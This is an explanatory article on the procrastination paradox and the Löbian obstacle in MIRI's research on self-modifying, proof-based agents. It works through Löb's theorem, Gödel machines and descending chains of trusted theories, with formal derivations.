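# The procrastination paradox: how a self-modifying logical agent can postpone a task forever

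## Background: agents that act on proofs, and what a theory can prove about itself

The procrastination paradox is a problem for self-modifying agents, which are programs that can rewrite their own code. It concerns an agent that acts only on formal proofs and relies on the proofs that its later versions will find. Such an agent can prove that an important task will get done later, but it has the same proof at every later moment, so it never does the task. Eliezer Yudkowsky described the problem in a 2013 technical report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California. The problem belongs to mathematical logic as much as to computer science, because it arises from limits on what a system of axioms can prove about its own proofs. Kurt Gödel published the first results on those limits in 1931. Most of the difficulty comes from a sharper result that Martin Löb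 published in 1955.

### Proofs as numbers

A theory is a set of axioms together with the rules of logic. The standard example is Peano arithmetic, or PA, whose axioms cover zero, "plus one", addition, multiplication and mathematical induction. ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory, is far stronger and is enough for most of mathematics. A proof in a theory is a finite list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier statements by a rule. A computer can check line by line whether a list is a proof, and the check always finishes.

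The statements of PA are only about numbers, but some of them amount to statements about proofs, because Gödel gave every formula and every proof a code number. Graham Priest, in an essay for *Inference* (2021), compares this to the way a computer stores a program as a string of 0s and 1s. For any numbers n and m, a machine can calculate whether n codes a proof of the statement with code m, and PA proves that it does or that it does not, whichever is true. "T proves φ", where T is a theory and φ any statement, can then be written as the arithmetic sentence "there is a number n that codes a proof of φ from the axioms of T". Logicians abbreviate this sentence as □φ.

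The fact that T proves φ is different from the sentence □φ. We establish the fact by producing a proof, while □φ is a formula that T may prove, refute or leave open. If T is sound, meaning that all its theorems are true of the ordinary natural numbers, it proves □φ only if a proof of φ exists. An unsound theory can prove □φ even when no proof of φ exists.

The sentence □φ has the form "for some number n, ...", which matters because logicians classify statements by how one could come to know them. A Π1 statement has the form "for every n, a checkable property holds", where "checkable" means that a calculation that always finishes decides each case. An example is "the dam holds every day from now on". One bad day refutes this, but no number of good days proves it. A Σ1 statement has the form "for some n, a checkable property holds", such as "the letter arrives on some day from now on". One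 delivery proves this, but no number of days without one refutes it. A Σ2 statement has the form "for some n, a Π1 statement holds", such as "from some day on, the tap never drips again". No single observation proves or refutes this, because a dry month may end and any drip may have been the last.

□φ is a Σ1 statement, because one proof is enough to make it true. PA proves every true Σ1 statement, since it can verify a case that makes the statement true, but it may be unable to prove a true Π1 statement. The goal in the paradox is also Σ1, since it only requires the agent to press a button at some time.

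### A consistent theory can be wrong

A theory is consistent if it proves no contradiction. Every sound theory is consistent, because contradictions are false, but a consistent theory need not be sound. The standard example of such a theory uses Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. The form needed for these agents applies to any theory T that includes PA and whose axioms a computer can recognise. If T is consistent, then T does not prove the statement "T is consistent". That statement is Π1, because it means "no number codes a T-proof of 0 = 1".

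If PA is consistent, it remains consistent when we add the false axiom "PA is inconsistent". Raatikainen gave this example of a consistent theory with false theorems in *extensions of PA that prove "false" statements*, a message to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics. If the enlarged theory led to a contradiction, PA alone would refute the new axiom. PA would then prove its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem rules out if PA is consistent.

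Raatikainen also wrote that Gödel's theorem keeps PA from proving its own inconsistency. Koskensilta (2006), in a reply under the same title, pointed out that this claim needs more than consistency, since a consistent but unsound theory may wrongly prove that it is inconsistent. The example does not depend on this claim, and it illustrates the correction. The enlarged theory proves that PA is inconsistent, and any PA-proof of a contradiction would also be a proof in the enlarged theory. The enlarged theory therefore proves its own inconsistency, although it is consistent.

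The theory proves the false Σ1 statement "some number codes a PA-proof of 0 = 1" without contradicting itself. It also proves that 0 does not code such a proof, that 1 does not, and so on for every number anyone could write down. But a proof has finitely many lines, so it can use only finitely many of these results, and no finite set of them rules out a larger number that codes such a proof. In the same way, an agent whose theory is consistent could have a proof that something will happen some day and also, for each particular day, a proof that it will not happen then.

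A theory's proof of its own consistency would also be weak evidence that it is consistent. The textbook chapter *The Unprovability of Consistency* points out that an inconsistent theory proves everything, including its own consistency. The theorem is more useful for comparing theories. If ZFC cannot prove that ZFC is consistent, then PA cannot prove it either, because ZFC proves everything that PA proves. A proof that a theory is trustworthy has to come from a theory that is stronger in this respect. This is awkward for an agent that wants to certify its own later versions, because its theory would have to be stronger than theirs.

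### Löb's theorem

Gödel's theorem concerns one statement, consistency. An agent that relies on somebody's proofs needs more: it must be able to pass from "there is a proof of φ" to φ, for whatever φ the proof is about. Löb found out exactly when a theory can make that step for its own proofs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* tells how he came to it. The logician Leon Henkin had asked in 1952 about a sentence that is equivalent to its own provability, a counterpart to Gödel's sentence, which is equivalent to its own unprovability. Is Henkin's sentence provable? Löb showed that it is, by way of a general theorem:

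If T proves "if T proves φ, then φ", then T proves φ.

If T is sound, every statement of the form □φ → φ is true, because whatever T proves is true. But by Löb's theorem, T proves □φ → φ only when it already proves φ, which makes the implication trivial. T therefore proves none of these statements for any φ it leaves undecided.

The proof needs three facts about provability, which hold for PA and for any stronger theory of the usual kind:

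- (a) If T proves φ, then T proves □φ.
- (b) T proves that if □(φ → ψ) and □φ, then □ψ.
- (c) T proves that if □φ, then □□φ.

Fact (a) holds because proofs can be coded as numbers and T can carry out the check on them. Fact (b) holds because the two proofs can be joined end to end and completed with one more line. Fact (c) is proved by carrying out the argument for (a) inside T, which takes about a dozen tedious pages for PA. The proof also uses Gödel's diagonal lemma, which introduces self-reference. For any property of numbers that arithmetic can express, the lemma supplies a sentence that T proves equivalent to the claim that the sentence's own code number has the property.

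Assume, then, that T proves □φ → φ.

1. By the diagonal lemma there is a sentence L for which T proves that L is equivalent to (□L → φ).
2. So T proves L → (□L → φ). By (a), T also proves that this implication is provable, and two uses of (b) turn that into □L → (□□L → □φ).
3. By (c), T proves □L → □□L. Together with step 2 this gives □L → □φ.
4. By the assumption, □φ → φ. So T proves □L → φ.
5. But □L → φ is equivalent to L, by step 1. So T proves L.
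6. By (a), T proves □L. With step 4, T proves φ.

The argument uses the assumption only at step 4. Before that, T has proved only that a proof of L would yield a proof of φ, which does not by itself establish φ.

*The Unprovability of Consistency* compares Löb's proof to a well-known sophism, Curry's paradox. Take the sentence "if this sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists", and assume it is true. Then the conditional holds and its condition is met, so Santa Claus exists. We have now derived Santa Claus's existence from the sentence's truth, which is all the sentence asserts, so the sentence is true and Santa Claus exists. Löb's proof is the same argument with "provable" in place of "true". This change avoids the paradox because a theory cannot always prove that if φ is provable, then φ. When a theory can prove this for a given φ, the argument goes through and the theory proves φ.

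Gödel's second theorem follows from Löb's theorem when φ is 0 = 1. Since 0 = 1 is false, "if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" is equivalent to "T does not prove 0 = 1", which means that T is consistent. If T proved this, then by Löb's theorem it would also prove 0 = 1 and so be inconsistent.

### An agent with a safe fallback

*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, the 2013 announcement of a paper by Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, gives a reason for making a self-modifying agent wait for proofs. Such an agent may change itself many times, and some of these changes could ruin it permanently, for instance by damaging the code that represents its goals. A statistical test has some chance of error each time. If a test lets through one fatal change in a hundred, and the errors are independent, the agent's chance of surviving a hundred changes is about 37 per cent. A proof from true axioms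 adds no such risk at each step. The changes also take place inside a computer chip, which is a very predictable environment.

The same announcement describes the model as "very far off from how a realistic AI would work". A commenter objected that there are countless ways to model a self-improving system, so work on one of them is unlikely to matter. The reply was that a crude formal model lets people state precisely what it cannot do, which is hard to do without a model. The paradox supports this modest claim, since it was discovered in models of this kind.

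The clearest version of the agent comes from Fallenstein and Soares, in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*. The agent makes an observation o and must choose an action. It has a fallback, an action it takes by default; "do nothing" will often serve, as it is at least unlikely to destroy the world. It also has a suggester, a clever program that nobody fully trusts. The suggester may propose another action a, but it must attach a formal proof, in some theory T, of the statement

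EU(o, a) ≥ EU(o, fallback),

where EU is expected utility. In words: the proposed action is at least as good as the fallback. A simple verifier checks the proof. If the proof is valid, the agent takes the proposed action, and otherwise it takes the fallback. Uncertainty about the world does not break the scheme, because EU can average over many possible environments. The agent never has to compute EU either. It needs only a definition of EU in the language of set theory, so that there is something to prove theorems about.

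An outside observer who assumes that T is sound, meaning that its theorems are true, can conclude that this agent never does worse in expected utility than its fallback. The agent either takes the fallback or takes an action that T proves to be at least as good.

The agent also treats its future self as part of the world. In older models, such as Marcus Hutter's AIXI, the agent assumes that its later versions will keep choosing the best actions. Fallenstein and Soares follow a framework by Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring in which the agent has no such guarantee. Each action determines both what the agent does outwardly, such as moving a robot arm, and what program it will run next. The agent can rewrite its code or leave it alone. Either way, the agent that acts at the next step is its successor, and the present agent has to work out how that successor will behave.

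### What it takes to approve a successor

Suppose the agent considers an action that would leave a successor of the same design in charge. The successor has its own suggester and fallback, and its verifier checks proofs in a theory T′. To take this action, the agent needs a proof in T that the action is at least as good as its current fallback. Fallenstein and Soares build this proof from three parts.

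One part is that the expected utility of the action is an average, over what the successor may observe next, of the results of what the successor would then do. The average includes a term for the case in which the boundary between agent and environment breaks down and the successor never acts as planned. Another part is that if the successor always took its own fallback, the outcome would be at least as good as under the agent's present fallback. Both are ordinary assumptions about the environment, and T can prove them in favourable cases.

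The agent must still show that the successor's choices are at least as good as its own fallback. The agent cannot check these choices one by one, since it does not know what the new suggester will suggest, but it can read the successor's code. From the code, T proves that for every observation the successor either takes its fallback or has found a T′-proof that its chosen action is at least as good. In the first case there is nothing left to show. In the second, the agent can conclude that T′ proves the action is at least as good, but it needs to conclude that the action is in fact at least as good.

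That step requires an axiom, and since the agent does not know in advance what it will have to apply it to, it requires one for every statement:

if T′ proves φ, then φ.

These axioms, one for each φ, make up the trust schema. If T contains them, the proof is complete and the agent can approve its successor. The agent itself then makes the argument that the outside observer made earlier.

The natural choice is T = T′, since an agent that leaves its code alone keeps its theory, and one that merely tidies up its code has no reason to switch. But by Löb's theorem, a consistent T cannot contain the trust schema for itself. The diagonal lemma makes it possible to write down a theory that extends ZFC and contains the schema for itself, but that theory proves every φ and is therefore inconsistent. As Fallenstein and Soares observe, it even proves that every possible action is at least as good as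 the successor's fallback. A verifier that uses this theory would approve anything.

With T = T′ = ZFC, which mathematicians generally take to be consistent, the schema is missing and the proof lacks its last step. The agent then cannot approve a successor that reasons as it does, even if the rewrite is plainly harmless. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff named this the Löbian obstacle. The agent takes the fallback because it has no proof in either direction, not because it has found a fault in its successor. More than a decade later, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, still count Löb's theorem as the serious obstacle for agents that must prove their actions acceptable. Such agents lack tiling, the ability to approve a successor of their own kind that can approve another, and so on without end.

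An agent can approve a successor that uses a weaker theory. Let T0 be ZFC, let T1 be T0 plus the trust schema for T0, let T2 be T1 plus the schema for T1, and so on. All these theories are consistent if ZFC together with a certain large infinite set (a strongly inaccessible cardinal) is consistent, which is a common assumption in set theory. An agent that uses T7 can approve a successor that uses T6, which can approve one that uses T5. After seven rewrites, the successor uses plain ZFC, and the sequence has no weaker theory left for it to trust. Fallenstein and Soares reasonably call this unsatisfactory, since each generation can prove less than its parent and the starting theory limits the number of rewrites.

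A looser schema or an infinite descending chain of theories might let the agent trust its successor. But the procrastination paradox shows that, with enough trust of this kind, an agent that ought to press a button can justify putting it off forever.

### Gödel machines

The best-known design for an agent of this kind predates the obstacle's name. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a computer that may rewrite any part of its own software, including its proof searcher, as soon as it has proved that the rewrite is useful. The machine starts with an ordinary problem-solving program, which may be mediocre, and runs the proof searcher beside it. The searcher works from axioms that describe the hardware, the initial software, what is known of the environment, and the utility function. It looks for a replacement program and a proof of a "target theorem", which states that switching to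 the replacement now has higher utility than keeping the current software. When the searcher finds both, the machine switches.

In a companion paper also titled *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber proves that every such switch is globally optimal in a particular sense. The alternative, leaving the software as it is, includes continuing the search and switching to any better replacement found later. If waiting for one of those had higher utility, the target theorem would be false and the machine could not have proved it. A relaxed version of the design also accepts rewrites that are equally good, as Fallenstein and Soares's agent does. The optimality proof assumes that the machine's axioms are consistent, but it needs the target theorem to be true, which consistency alone does not guarantee, as the enlarged version of PA shows.

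Schmidhuber knew that Gödel's results apply. A machine of this design has to ignore any improvement whose value it cannot prove, but he did not think this a serious loss, since humans could not do much about an unprovable improvement either. Fallenstein and Soares argue that the loss is larger than it looks. They describe a Gödel machine as an agent whose fallback is to remain a Gödel machine. If it considered rewriting itself into another Gödel machine that checks proofs in the same theory, it would have to rely on that theory's proofs. But the theory cannot prove even its own consistency, so the machine faces the Löbian obstacle. It could restrict itself to successors with weaker theories, which has the drawback already described.

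The fallback creates a second difficulty, which an agent that does nothing by default does not have. To prove that a rewrite is strictly better than no rewrite, the machine must prove some limit on how well it would do if left unchanged. But it cannot rule out that its theory is inconsistent. If the theory were inconsistent, the machine could verify any policy, provided its suggester happened on a proof that used the contradiction, and by luck that policy might be the best possible one. Fallenstein and Soares conclude that the machine cannot prove any action strictly better than leaving itself unchanged.

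That conclusion is probably a little too sweeping. Schmidhuber notes that some simple tasks have short, trivial proofs of target theorems. Such a task could be one where a rewrite provably earns the highest possible reward at once and any delay reduces the reward. What an unchanged machine might verify later then doesn't matter. It does matter when the value of a rewrite depends on proofs still to come. This is true even of Schmidhuber's own example of an easy case, a rewrite that doubles the speed of part of the proof searcher. A faster search is an advantage only if the things it proves are true, and the machine's theory cannot prove that they are. The design is meant for long chains of self-improvement, which consist largely of rewrites like this one.

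Working systems that rewrite themselves have avoided the problem by not requiring proofs. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues presented in 2025, is a coding agent that edits its own code. It runs each edited version on a set of programming benchmarks, keeps the versions that still function, and tends to build further on those with good scores. Löb's theorem is no obstacle to judging edits by test scores, but this method brings back a risk of error at every step, which proofs were meant to avoid.

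## The button argument, step by step

The Löbian obstacle makes an agent so cautious that it rejects a harmless rewrite because its proof lacks one line. The natural remedy is to supply the missing trust in a form that Löb's theorem permits. By 2013 Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had found an infinite descending chain of theories in which each theory contains the trust schema for the next and none needs the schema for itself. But Fallenstein (2013) pointed out in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent* that the theories in their chain are consistent but unsound. The procrastination paradox shows how an agent using theories like these could postpone a task forever.

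The paradox first appeared in "The Procrastination Paradox", a short technical note Yudkowsky wrote for a MIRI workshop on logic, probability and reflection held from 14 to 20 December 2013. Results from earlier workshops had taken a long time to appear even as drafts, but according to Benja Fallenstein's post *Results from MIRI's December workshop*, the participants wrote these up in rough form during the workshop and in the days after it. MIRI released seven such reports, including Yudkowsky's.

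Fallenstein and Soares stated the argument in its simplest form the following year, with one agent, one theory and two actions. MIRI's *New paper* (2014) announced their work in May, and the AGI-14 conference on artificial general intelligence accepted it. By then, Yudkowsky had used a version of the argument in his note to challenge one way around the Löbian obstacle, and Fallenstein had used another version in a note to challenge a second way, a system that uses probabilities.

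### The argument in words

An agent with the button goal wants the button pressed at some time and does not care when. At each step it can press the button or do nothing. If it does nothing, its code stays the same and it faces the same situation at the next step. Doing nothing therefore amounts to approving an identical copy of the agent as its successor.

Suppose the agent does not press the button now. At the next step, its successor will either press it or have found an argument that it will be pressed later. The agent concludes that the button will be pressed either way, so it may wait. But the same reasoning applies at every later step, so the agent never presses the button.

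Fallenstein and Soares explain the paradox's name by analogy with a person who keeps planning to do some work "later". The comparison is loose because a human procrastinator usually wants to do something else first, whereas this agent gains nothing by waiting and does so because it has a proof that waiting does no harm.

The agent cannot predict its successor's action by simulating it, because the successor runs the same program on the same input, and the agent would have to finish the calculation it is still in the middle of. A smarter successor is even harder to predict. MIRI's *New report*, which announces a later paper by Fallenstein and Soares, explains that an agent able to predict a smarter successor's actions in detail would already be as smart as the successor. The agent has to rely instead on general facts about the successor's code, in this case that the successor departs from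 its fallback only when it has a valid proof.

### The formal version

The set-up in Fallenstein and Soares is a special case of their general agent with only one possible observation, so the notation can omit it. Action 1 is pressing the button and action 0 is waiting. The agent and all its successors check proofs in the same theory T, which extends ZFC and contains the trust schema for itself. The fallback is action 1, so an agent without a proof presses the button.

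Let s stand for the action that the successor's program will choose. Two equations give the expected utilities:

EU(1) = 1

EU(0) = EU(s)

Pressing the button achieves the goal, so it has the highest possible value, 1. Waiting has the same value as the successor's choice, because delay doesn't reduce the value of achieving the goal.

The agent will wait if its suggester supplies a T-proof that EU(0) ≥ EU(1), meaning that waiting is at least as good as pressing. T can prove each of the following lines:

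1. EU(0) = EU(s), by the second equation.
2. Either s = 1, or T proves that action s is at least as good as pressing. This follows from the successor's code: the verifier allows only the fallback or an action with a valid proof.
3. If s = 1, then EU(s) = EU(1), so EU(s) ≥ EU(1).
4. If T proves that action s is at least as good as pressing, then EU(s) ≥ EU(1). **This line uses the trust schema.**
5. So EU(s) ≥ EU(1) in either case, by lines 2, 3 and 4.
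6. So EU(0) ≥ EU(1), by lines 1 and 5.

The last line is the theorem the verifier asks for, and the agent waits.

The proof needs very little trust. The successor has only two actions, and if it chooses to press, line 4 says nothing more than that pressing is at least as good as pressing. Only the case of waiting needs an axiom, and a single one is enough:

if T proves EU(0) ≥ EU(1), then EU(0) ≥ EU(1).

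The statement inside this axiom is the one the agent is trying to prove. In effect, the agent approves waiting because it would accept its successor's proof that waiting is fine. The derivation never assumes that such a proof exists, so it isn't circular. If the successor has no proof, it presses the button, and waiting has done no harm.

Löb's theorem gives the same result more abstractly, because it implies that any theory containing this axiom proves EU(0) ≥ EU(1). Löb's argument constructs a self-referring sentence, but the button argument doesn't need one because the self-reference is already present in an agent that reasons about a copy of its own program.

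### Steps 0, 1 and 2

At step 0 the suggester proposes waiting and attaches the six-line proof. The verifier finds the proof valid, so the agent waits. T has proved that the successor's action will be at least as good as pressing, but not which action that will be.

At step 1, the same program runs on the same observation. The suggester is deterministic, so it makes the same proposal with the same proof. The proof doesn't refer to the step number or to earlier events, so it is as valid as before. The agent at step 0 relied on its successor either to press the button or to have a proof that it doesn't need to. The successor has such a proof, but that proof relies in the same way on the agent at step 2.

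At step 2 the agent again receives the proposal and the proof, and again it waits. It has now gone three steps without pressing the button, and the same will happen at every later step.

Since every step is the same, the agent either presses at step 0 or never presses. An outside observer can see this at once, but the six lines of the argument don't rely on it. In them, the successor could choose either way, and the outcome would be good in both cases.

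The suggester doesn't have to propose waiting, and if it proposed nothing, the agent would press the button. But the verifier is supposed to ensure that the agent never does worse than its fallback, whatever the suggester proposes. That guarantee fails here, because the fallback would get the button pressed immediately, while the agent never presses it.

A stricter verifier could require a proof that an action is better than the fallback, instead of at least as good. That would block the six-line argument, which shows only that waiting is no worse. It would also block every rewrite that leaves the agent's prospects unchanged, including routine code cleanup, which a self-modifying agent ought to be able to do.

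### The proof does not go through a contradiction

T contains the trust schema for itself, so by Löb's theorem it is inconsistent and proves every statement, including that waiting is fine and that 0 = 1. A reader might therefore dismiss the example as just another consequence of the inconsistency.

The whole argument would still work in a logic where contradictions did not imply everything, so switching to such a logic would not by itself get the button pressed. The argument never derives a contradiction and uses it to prove something else. Lines 1, 2 and 3 follow directly from the set-up and the code. Line 4 expresses the seemingly reasonable belief that the successor's proofs are correct. The remaining lines are ordinary reasoning by cases.

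Fallenstein and Soares introduced the button for much the same reason. The theorems of Gödel and Löb depend on detailed properties of formal proofs, so one might suspect that the Löbian obstacle is an artefact of building agents around such proofs. The informal button argument uses none of those details and requires only that an agent trust its successor's reasoning enough, whatever form that reasoning takes. The note on the probabilistic system supports their argument, since the paradox recurs there in almost the same form.

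The example also shows that an agent can prove that an action achieves a goal and still not achieve it. A reader of *Tiling Agents*, a post on the Alignment Forum, drew this lesson from the paradox and asked whether there is a class of statements for which proof does guarantee the result. Several of the proposed repairs are attempts to find such a class.

### An equation that fixes no value

The second equation of the set-up, EU(0) = EU(s), has a gap. If the successor presses, then s = 1 and the equation gives EU(0) = EU(1) = 1, as it should. If the successor waits, then s = 0 and the equation becomes

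EU(0) = EU(0).

When everyone waits, the equation holds whether EU(0) is 1, 0.3 or 0, so it doesn't determine the value of waiting. Waiting is like a voucher that can be exchanged only for another of the same kind. People can agree on any price for it because nobody ever exchanges it for goods. The theorem EU(0) ≥ EU(1) sets the value of waiting at 1, the value of actually pressing the button.

The post *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* describes a version with a separate agent at each step. No agent presses the button in this version either, and every agent trusts that a later one will.

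The six-line proof still works if the utility function gives no credit for a button that is never pressed. Suppose EU(0) is 1 if some successor eventually presses and 0 if none ever does, which fixes the value of waiting in every case. The only fact about EU(0) that the proof uses is EU(0) = EU(s), which remains true. If the successor presses, both sides are 1. If it waits, then s is 0 and both sides are EU(0).

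So T still proves EU(0) ≥ EU(1), which now means that some successor will press the button. Since the agent and every successor wait, the theorem is false. The better definition doesn't change the decision, but the theorem is now wrong about the button, whereas before it was a claim about an undetermined value.

This definition also shows how the contradiction in T arises. The agent's choice is the result of a finite calculation, so T can prove that the agent waits. All the successors run the same program on the same observation, so T also proves that none of them ever presses the button and that EU(0) = 0. This contradicts the theorem the agent acted on. The agent does not detect the contradiction because its verifier checks only whether the attached proof is valid and does not look for a proof of the opposite.

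This contradiction depends on the program and theory being the same at every step. In an endless chain of different theories, a single finite calculation no longer covers all the successors, and the theories can remain consistent while the agents wait.

The repaired definition also shows which assumption is false. It is the one axiom that line 4 needs, which says that if T proves that waiting is as good as pressing, then waiting is as good as pressing. T does prove this, but waiting is not as good. The axiom looks safe because the corresponding statement about ZFC is true, provided that ZFC is sound. An outside observer can safely believe that whatever ZFC proves is true, because ZFC does not contain that belief among its axioms. T, however, does contain the axiom about its own proofs, and an agent that uses the axiom to justify waiting makes it false.

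### Why an agent that uses ZFC presses

If the agent and its successors use plain ZFC instead, lines 1, 2 and 3 are still provable, with "ZFC proves" in place of "T proves", but line 4 is not available. The agent can still prove that waiting is harmless if ZFC does not prove that waiting is as good as pressing, because the successor will then press. To use this, the agent would have to show that ZFC has no such proof. If ZFC is consistent, it cannot show this about any statement, because an inconsistent theory proves everything, so showing that even one statement is unprovable in ZFC would prove that ZFC is consistent.

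The six-line proof is thus incomplete, so the agent falls back on pressing the button. Fallenstein and Soares describe the Löbian obstacle as the way ZFC solves the procrastination paradox. The missing axiom would have let this agent put off pressing the button forever. Its absence also keeps an agent from approving a harmless rewrite.

If ZFC is consistent, even a cleverer suggester cannot find a ZFC-proof that waiting is acceptable under the repaired definition of EU(0). If it found one, the agent would wait at step 0 and at every later step. Tracing the program would then give a ZFC-proof that EU(0) = 0, meaning that waiting has zero utility. This contradicts the suggester's proof that waiting is as good as pressing. The agent therefore presses at step 0, whatever its suggester proposes.

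Since the agent presses, a successor running the same program would press too, so delaying the press by one step would do no harm. ZFC can prove this by working through the program to its end. But the agent's own suggester can never supply that proof. If it did, the agent would wait, its successors would do the same, and the proof would be wrong.

The choice of fallback affects how much of the agent's success can be attributed to ZFC. If the fallback were to do nothing, a ZFC agent could still press the button, since pressing has the highest possible value and ZFC easily proves that it is at least as good as anything else. But the agent would press only if the suggester proposed it. If the suggester never did, the agent would wait forever without breaking its guarantee, because it would be doing exactly as well as its fallback. If the fallback is to press, waiting forever is worse than the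 fallback, so an agent that does so has a verifier that failed.

The same caution hurts the agent when it has a good reason to wait. Suppose that a substitute for the button, worth 0.5, works today, while the real button, worth 1, works only from tomorrow. The agent's fallback is to use the substitute and stop. It would clearly do better to leave a successor in charge whose fallback is to press the real button. But the successor might take some other action because of a ZFC-proof, and the agent cannot show by general reasoning that such a proof would be right. Unless the agent can work through the successor's whole calculation in advance, it uses the substitute.

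### The double test

A repair of the Löbian obstacle must therefore avoid bringing back the paradox, as Fallenstein and Soares warn. Every proposal must let the agent approve a successor of its own kind, which can approve another in turn, and must also lead the agent or one of its successors to press the button after a finite number of steps.

Approving a successor and pressing the button are each easy to achieve alone. An agent that approves everything will approve its successor, and an agent that always takes its fallback will press at once. Neither of the two agents considered here does both, since the one with the self-trusting theory T approves its successor but never presses, and the ZFC agent presses but cannot approve its successor.

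Agents that use the finite sequence of theories starting from ZFC do eventually press the button. An agent that uses T7 can wait, and so can its successors, but after at most seven delays the decision reaches an agent that uses plain ZFC and presses. Each delay is justified because a later agent does press the button. But the sequence ends at ZFC, so these agents cannot tile.

Passing both halves is a minimum requirement. *Vingean Reflection*, a list of open problems from a later MIRI workshop, reports that the solutions then available handled both the Löbian obstacle and the procrastination paradox but were "by no means satisfactory". Their success on these two standard examples had made their remaining flaws harder to see.

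## Why an endless chain of trust can be consistent and still prove a falsehood

The sequence from T7 down to ZFC gets around Löb's theorem because each theory trusts a weaker one instead of itself, but it runs out of weaker theories. An infinite descending chain has no last theory. The agent at step n checks proofs in a theory T(n), and its successor uses T(n+1). Since T(n) contains the trust schema for T(n+1), every agent can approve the next one.

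Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's chain has this form, and it is consistent if ZFC is. Agents that use it still never press the button, because each one waits after proving the false statement that some later agent will press it.

### A definition without a starting point

The simplest way to define such a chain is to let T(n) consist of PA and, for every statement φ, the axiom

if T(n+1) proves φ, then φ.

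This definition looks circular, since T(0) depends on T(1), which depends on T(2), and so on. The usual factorial definition also refers to itself, but it computes the value for n from the value for n−1 and stops at 0. Here the index keeps increasing without end, so it is not obvious that any sequence of theories fits the definition, or that only one does.

Stiennon settles both points in *Recursively-defined logical theories are well-defined*, which writes up a result that Will Sawin and Fallenstein proved at the December 2013 workshop. A sequence exists because each axiom is a finite sentence that only has to mention a formula describing the theorems of T(n+1). The diagonal lemma supplies a single formula that describes all the theories and refers to itself wherever it has to mention the next one.

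There is only one such sequence. Let U and V be two sequences that PA proves to fit the definition, and suppose PA also proves that U(n) and V(n) have the same theorems for every n. Each U(n) includes PA, so it proves this too. The axioms of U(n) and V(n) differ only in that one set mentions U(n+1) where the other mentions V(n+1), and U(n) can prove that this makes no difference. So U(n) proves all the axioms of V(n), and the reverse holds for the same reason. The two sequences therefore have the same theorems. PA can carry out this whole argument, so it proves that if PA proves that U and V agree, then they agree. PA then proves that they agree by Löb's theorem, which replaces the starting point of an ordinary recursive definition.

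By Stiennon's theorem, the only sequence that fits the simple definition is one in which every theory is inconsistent, which makes it useless. Such a sequence fits because, if T(n+1) proves 0 = 1, PA can prove that it does, and the axiom "if T(n+1) proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" then makes T(n) inconsistent as well.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's chain avoids this because every axiom carries a condition:

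if n does not code a ZFC-proof of 0 = 1, then: if T(n+1) proves φ, then φ.

If ZFC is consistent, the condition holds for every n, and PA can confirm it for any particular n by calculation. T(n) therefore still proves the whole trust schema for T(n+1). But PA cannot prove that the condition holds for all n, because that would amount to proving that ZFC is consistent. PA therefore also cannot prove that a sequence of inconsistent theories fits the definition, so the argument against the simple chain fails here.

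Every chain of this kind needs some gap between the single cases and the general claim. *Reflection ranks and ordinal analysis* (Pakhomov and Walsh, 2018) gives a new proof of a theorem that Harvey Friedman, Smoryński and Solovay found independently. The theorem concerns any chain that starts with a consistent theory and whose theories a program can list one after another. Even if each theory proves the next one consistent, the basic arithmetic they all share cannot prove that every one of them does. The theorem applies to chains of trust because the trust schema implies consistency when φ is 0 = 1.

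### Why the theories are consistent

A comment on the post *Waterfall Truth Predicates* credits the proof of consistency to Jacob Hilton. The first part of the proof, which is carried out in ZFC, begins by supposing that the condition fails somewhere.

1. Suppose that ZFC is inconsistent, and let N be the smallest number that codes a ZFC-proof of 0 = 1.
2. The condition on the extra axioms of T(N) is false, and PA can check that it is. So T(N) has the same theorems as PA.
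3. T(N−1) is then PA with the trust schema for PA. T(N−2) is PA with the trust schema for T(N−1), and so on up to T(0), which is N steps above PA.
4. ZFC proves that the theorems of PA are true and that each of these steps leads from true theorems to true theorems. So T(0) is consistent.

ZFC proves that if ZFC is inconsistent, then T(0) is consistent, or equivalently, that if T(0) is inconsistent, then ZFC is consistent.

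The rest of the argument takes place outside ZFC. Suppose that T(0) were inconsistent. ZFC could verify the contradiction, so it would prove that T(0) is inconsistent and hence that ZFC is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, ZFC would then be inconsistent. So if ZFC is consistent, T(0) is too.

The other theories are consistent because T(0) contains all of them. If T(n+1) proves φ, the proof can be checked in T(n), so T(n) proves "T(n+1) proves φ" and then φ by the trust schema. Each theory therefore proves everything that the next one proves. T(n) also proves that T(n+1) is consistent, which T(n+1) cannot prove.

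In an online discussion, one critic argued for giving up on the chain because it can never be more useful than a single theory that already contains all of it. But an agent that uses T(0) can approve a successor that uses T(1), and it cannot approve one that uses T(0). The objection would also rule out every sound theory. Adding the statement that a sound theory is consistent always makes it stronger, so an agent that refused to use a theory whenever a stronger one was available could not use any sound theory. The critic also doubted that T(0) contains the other theories unless they are sound. But the argument that it does only requires a theory to check a finite proof, and an unsound theory that includes PA can do that as well as a sound one.

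### Why the theories are unsound

Number the agents so that agent m uses T(m), and let B(k) be the statement "some agent from number k on presses the button". Suppose each agent waits if its theory proves that a later agent will press, and otherwise presses. Agent m then presses exactly when T(m) does not prove B(m+1). The statement B refers to proofs of B, but the diagonal lemma allows this. For any n, T(n) proves each of these lines:

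1. Either agent n+1 presses, or T(n+1) proves B(n+2). This is how agent n+1 decides.
2. If agent n+1 presses, then B(n+1) is true.
3. If T(n+1) proves B(n+2), then B(n+2) is true. **This line uses the trust schema.**
4. If B(n+2) is true, then B(n+1) is true, because an agent from n+2 on is also an agent from n+1 on.
5. So B(n+1) is true.

T(n) therefore proves B(n+1), and agent n waits. This holds for every n, so no agent ever presses the button, and all these theorems are false. The theories are all consistent but unsound. The argument applies to any chain of theories that a program can list and in which each theory proves the trust schema for the next, so it doesn't depend on the particular condition in Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's axioms.

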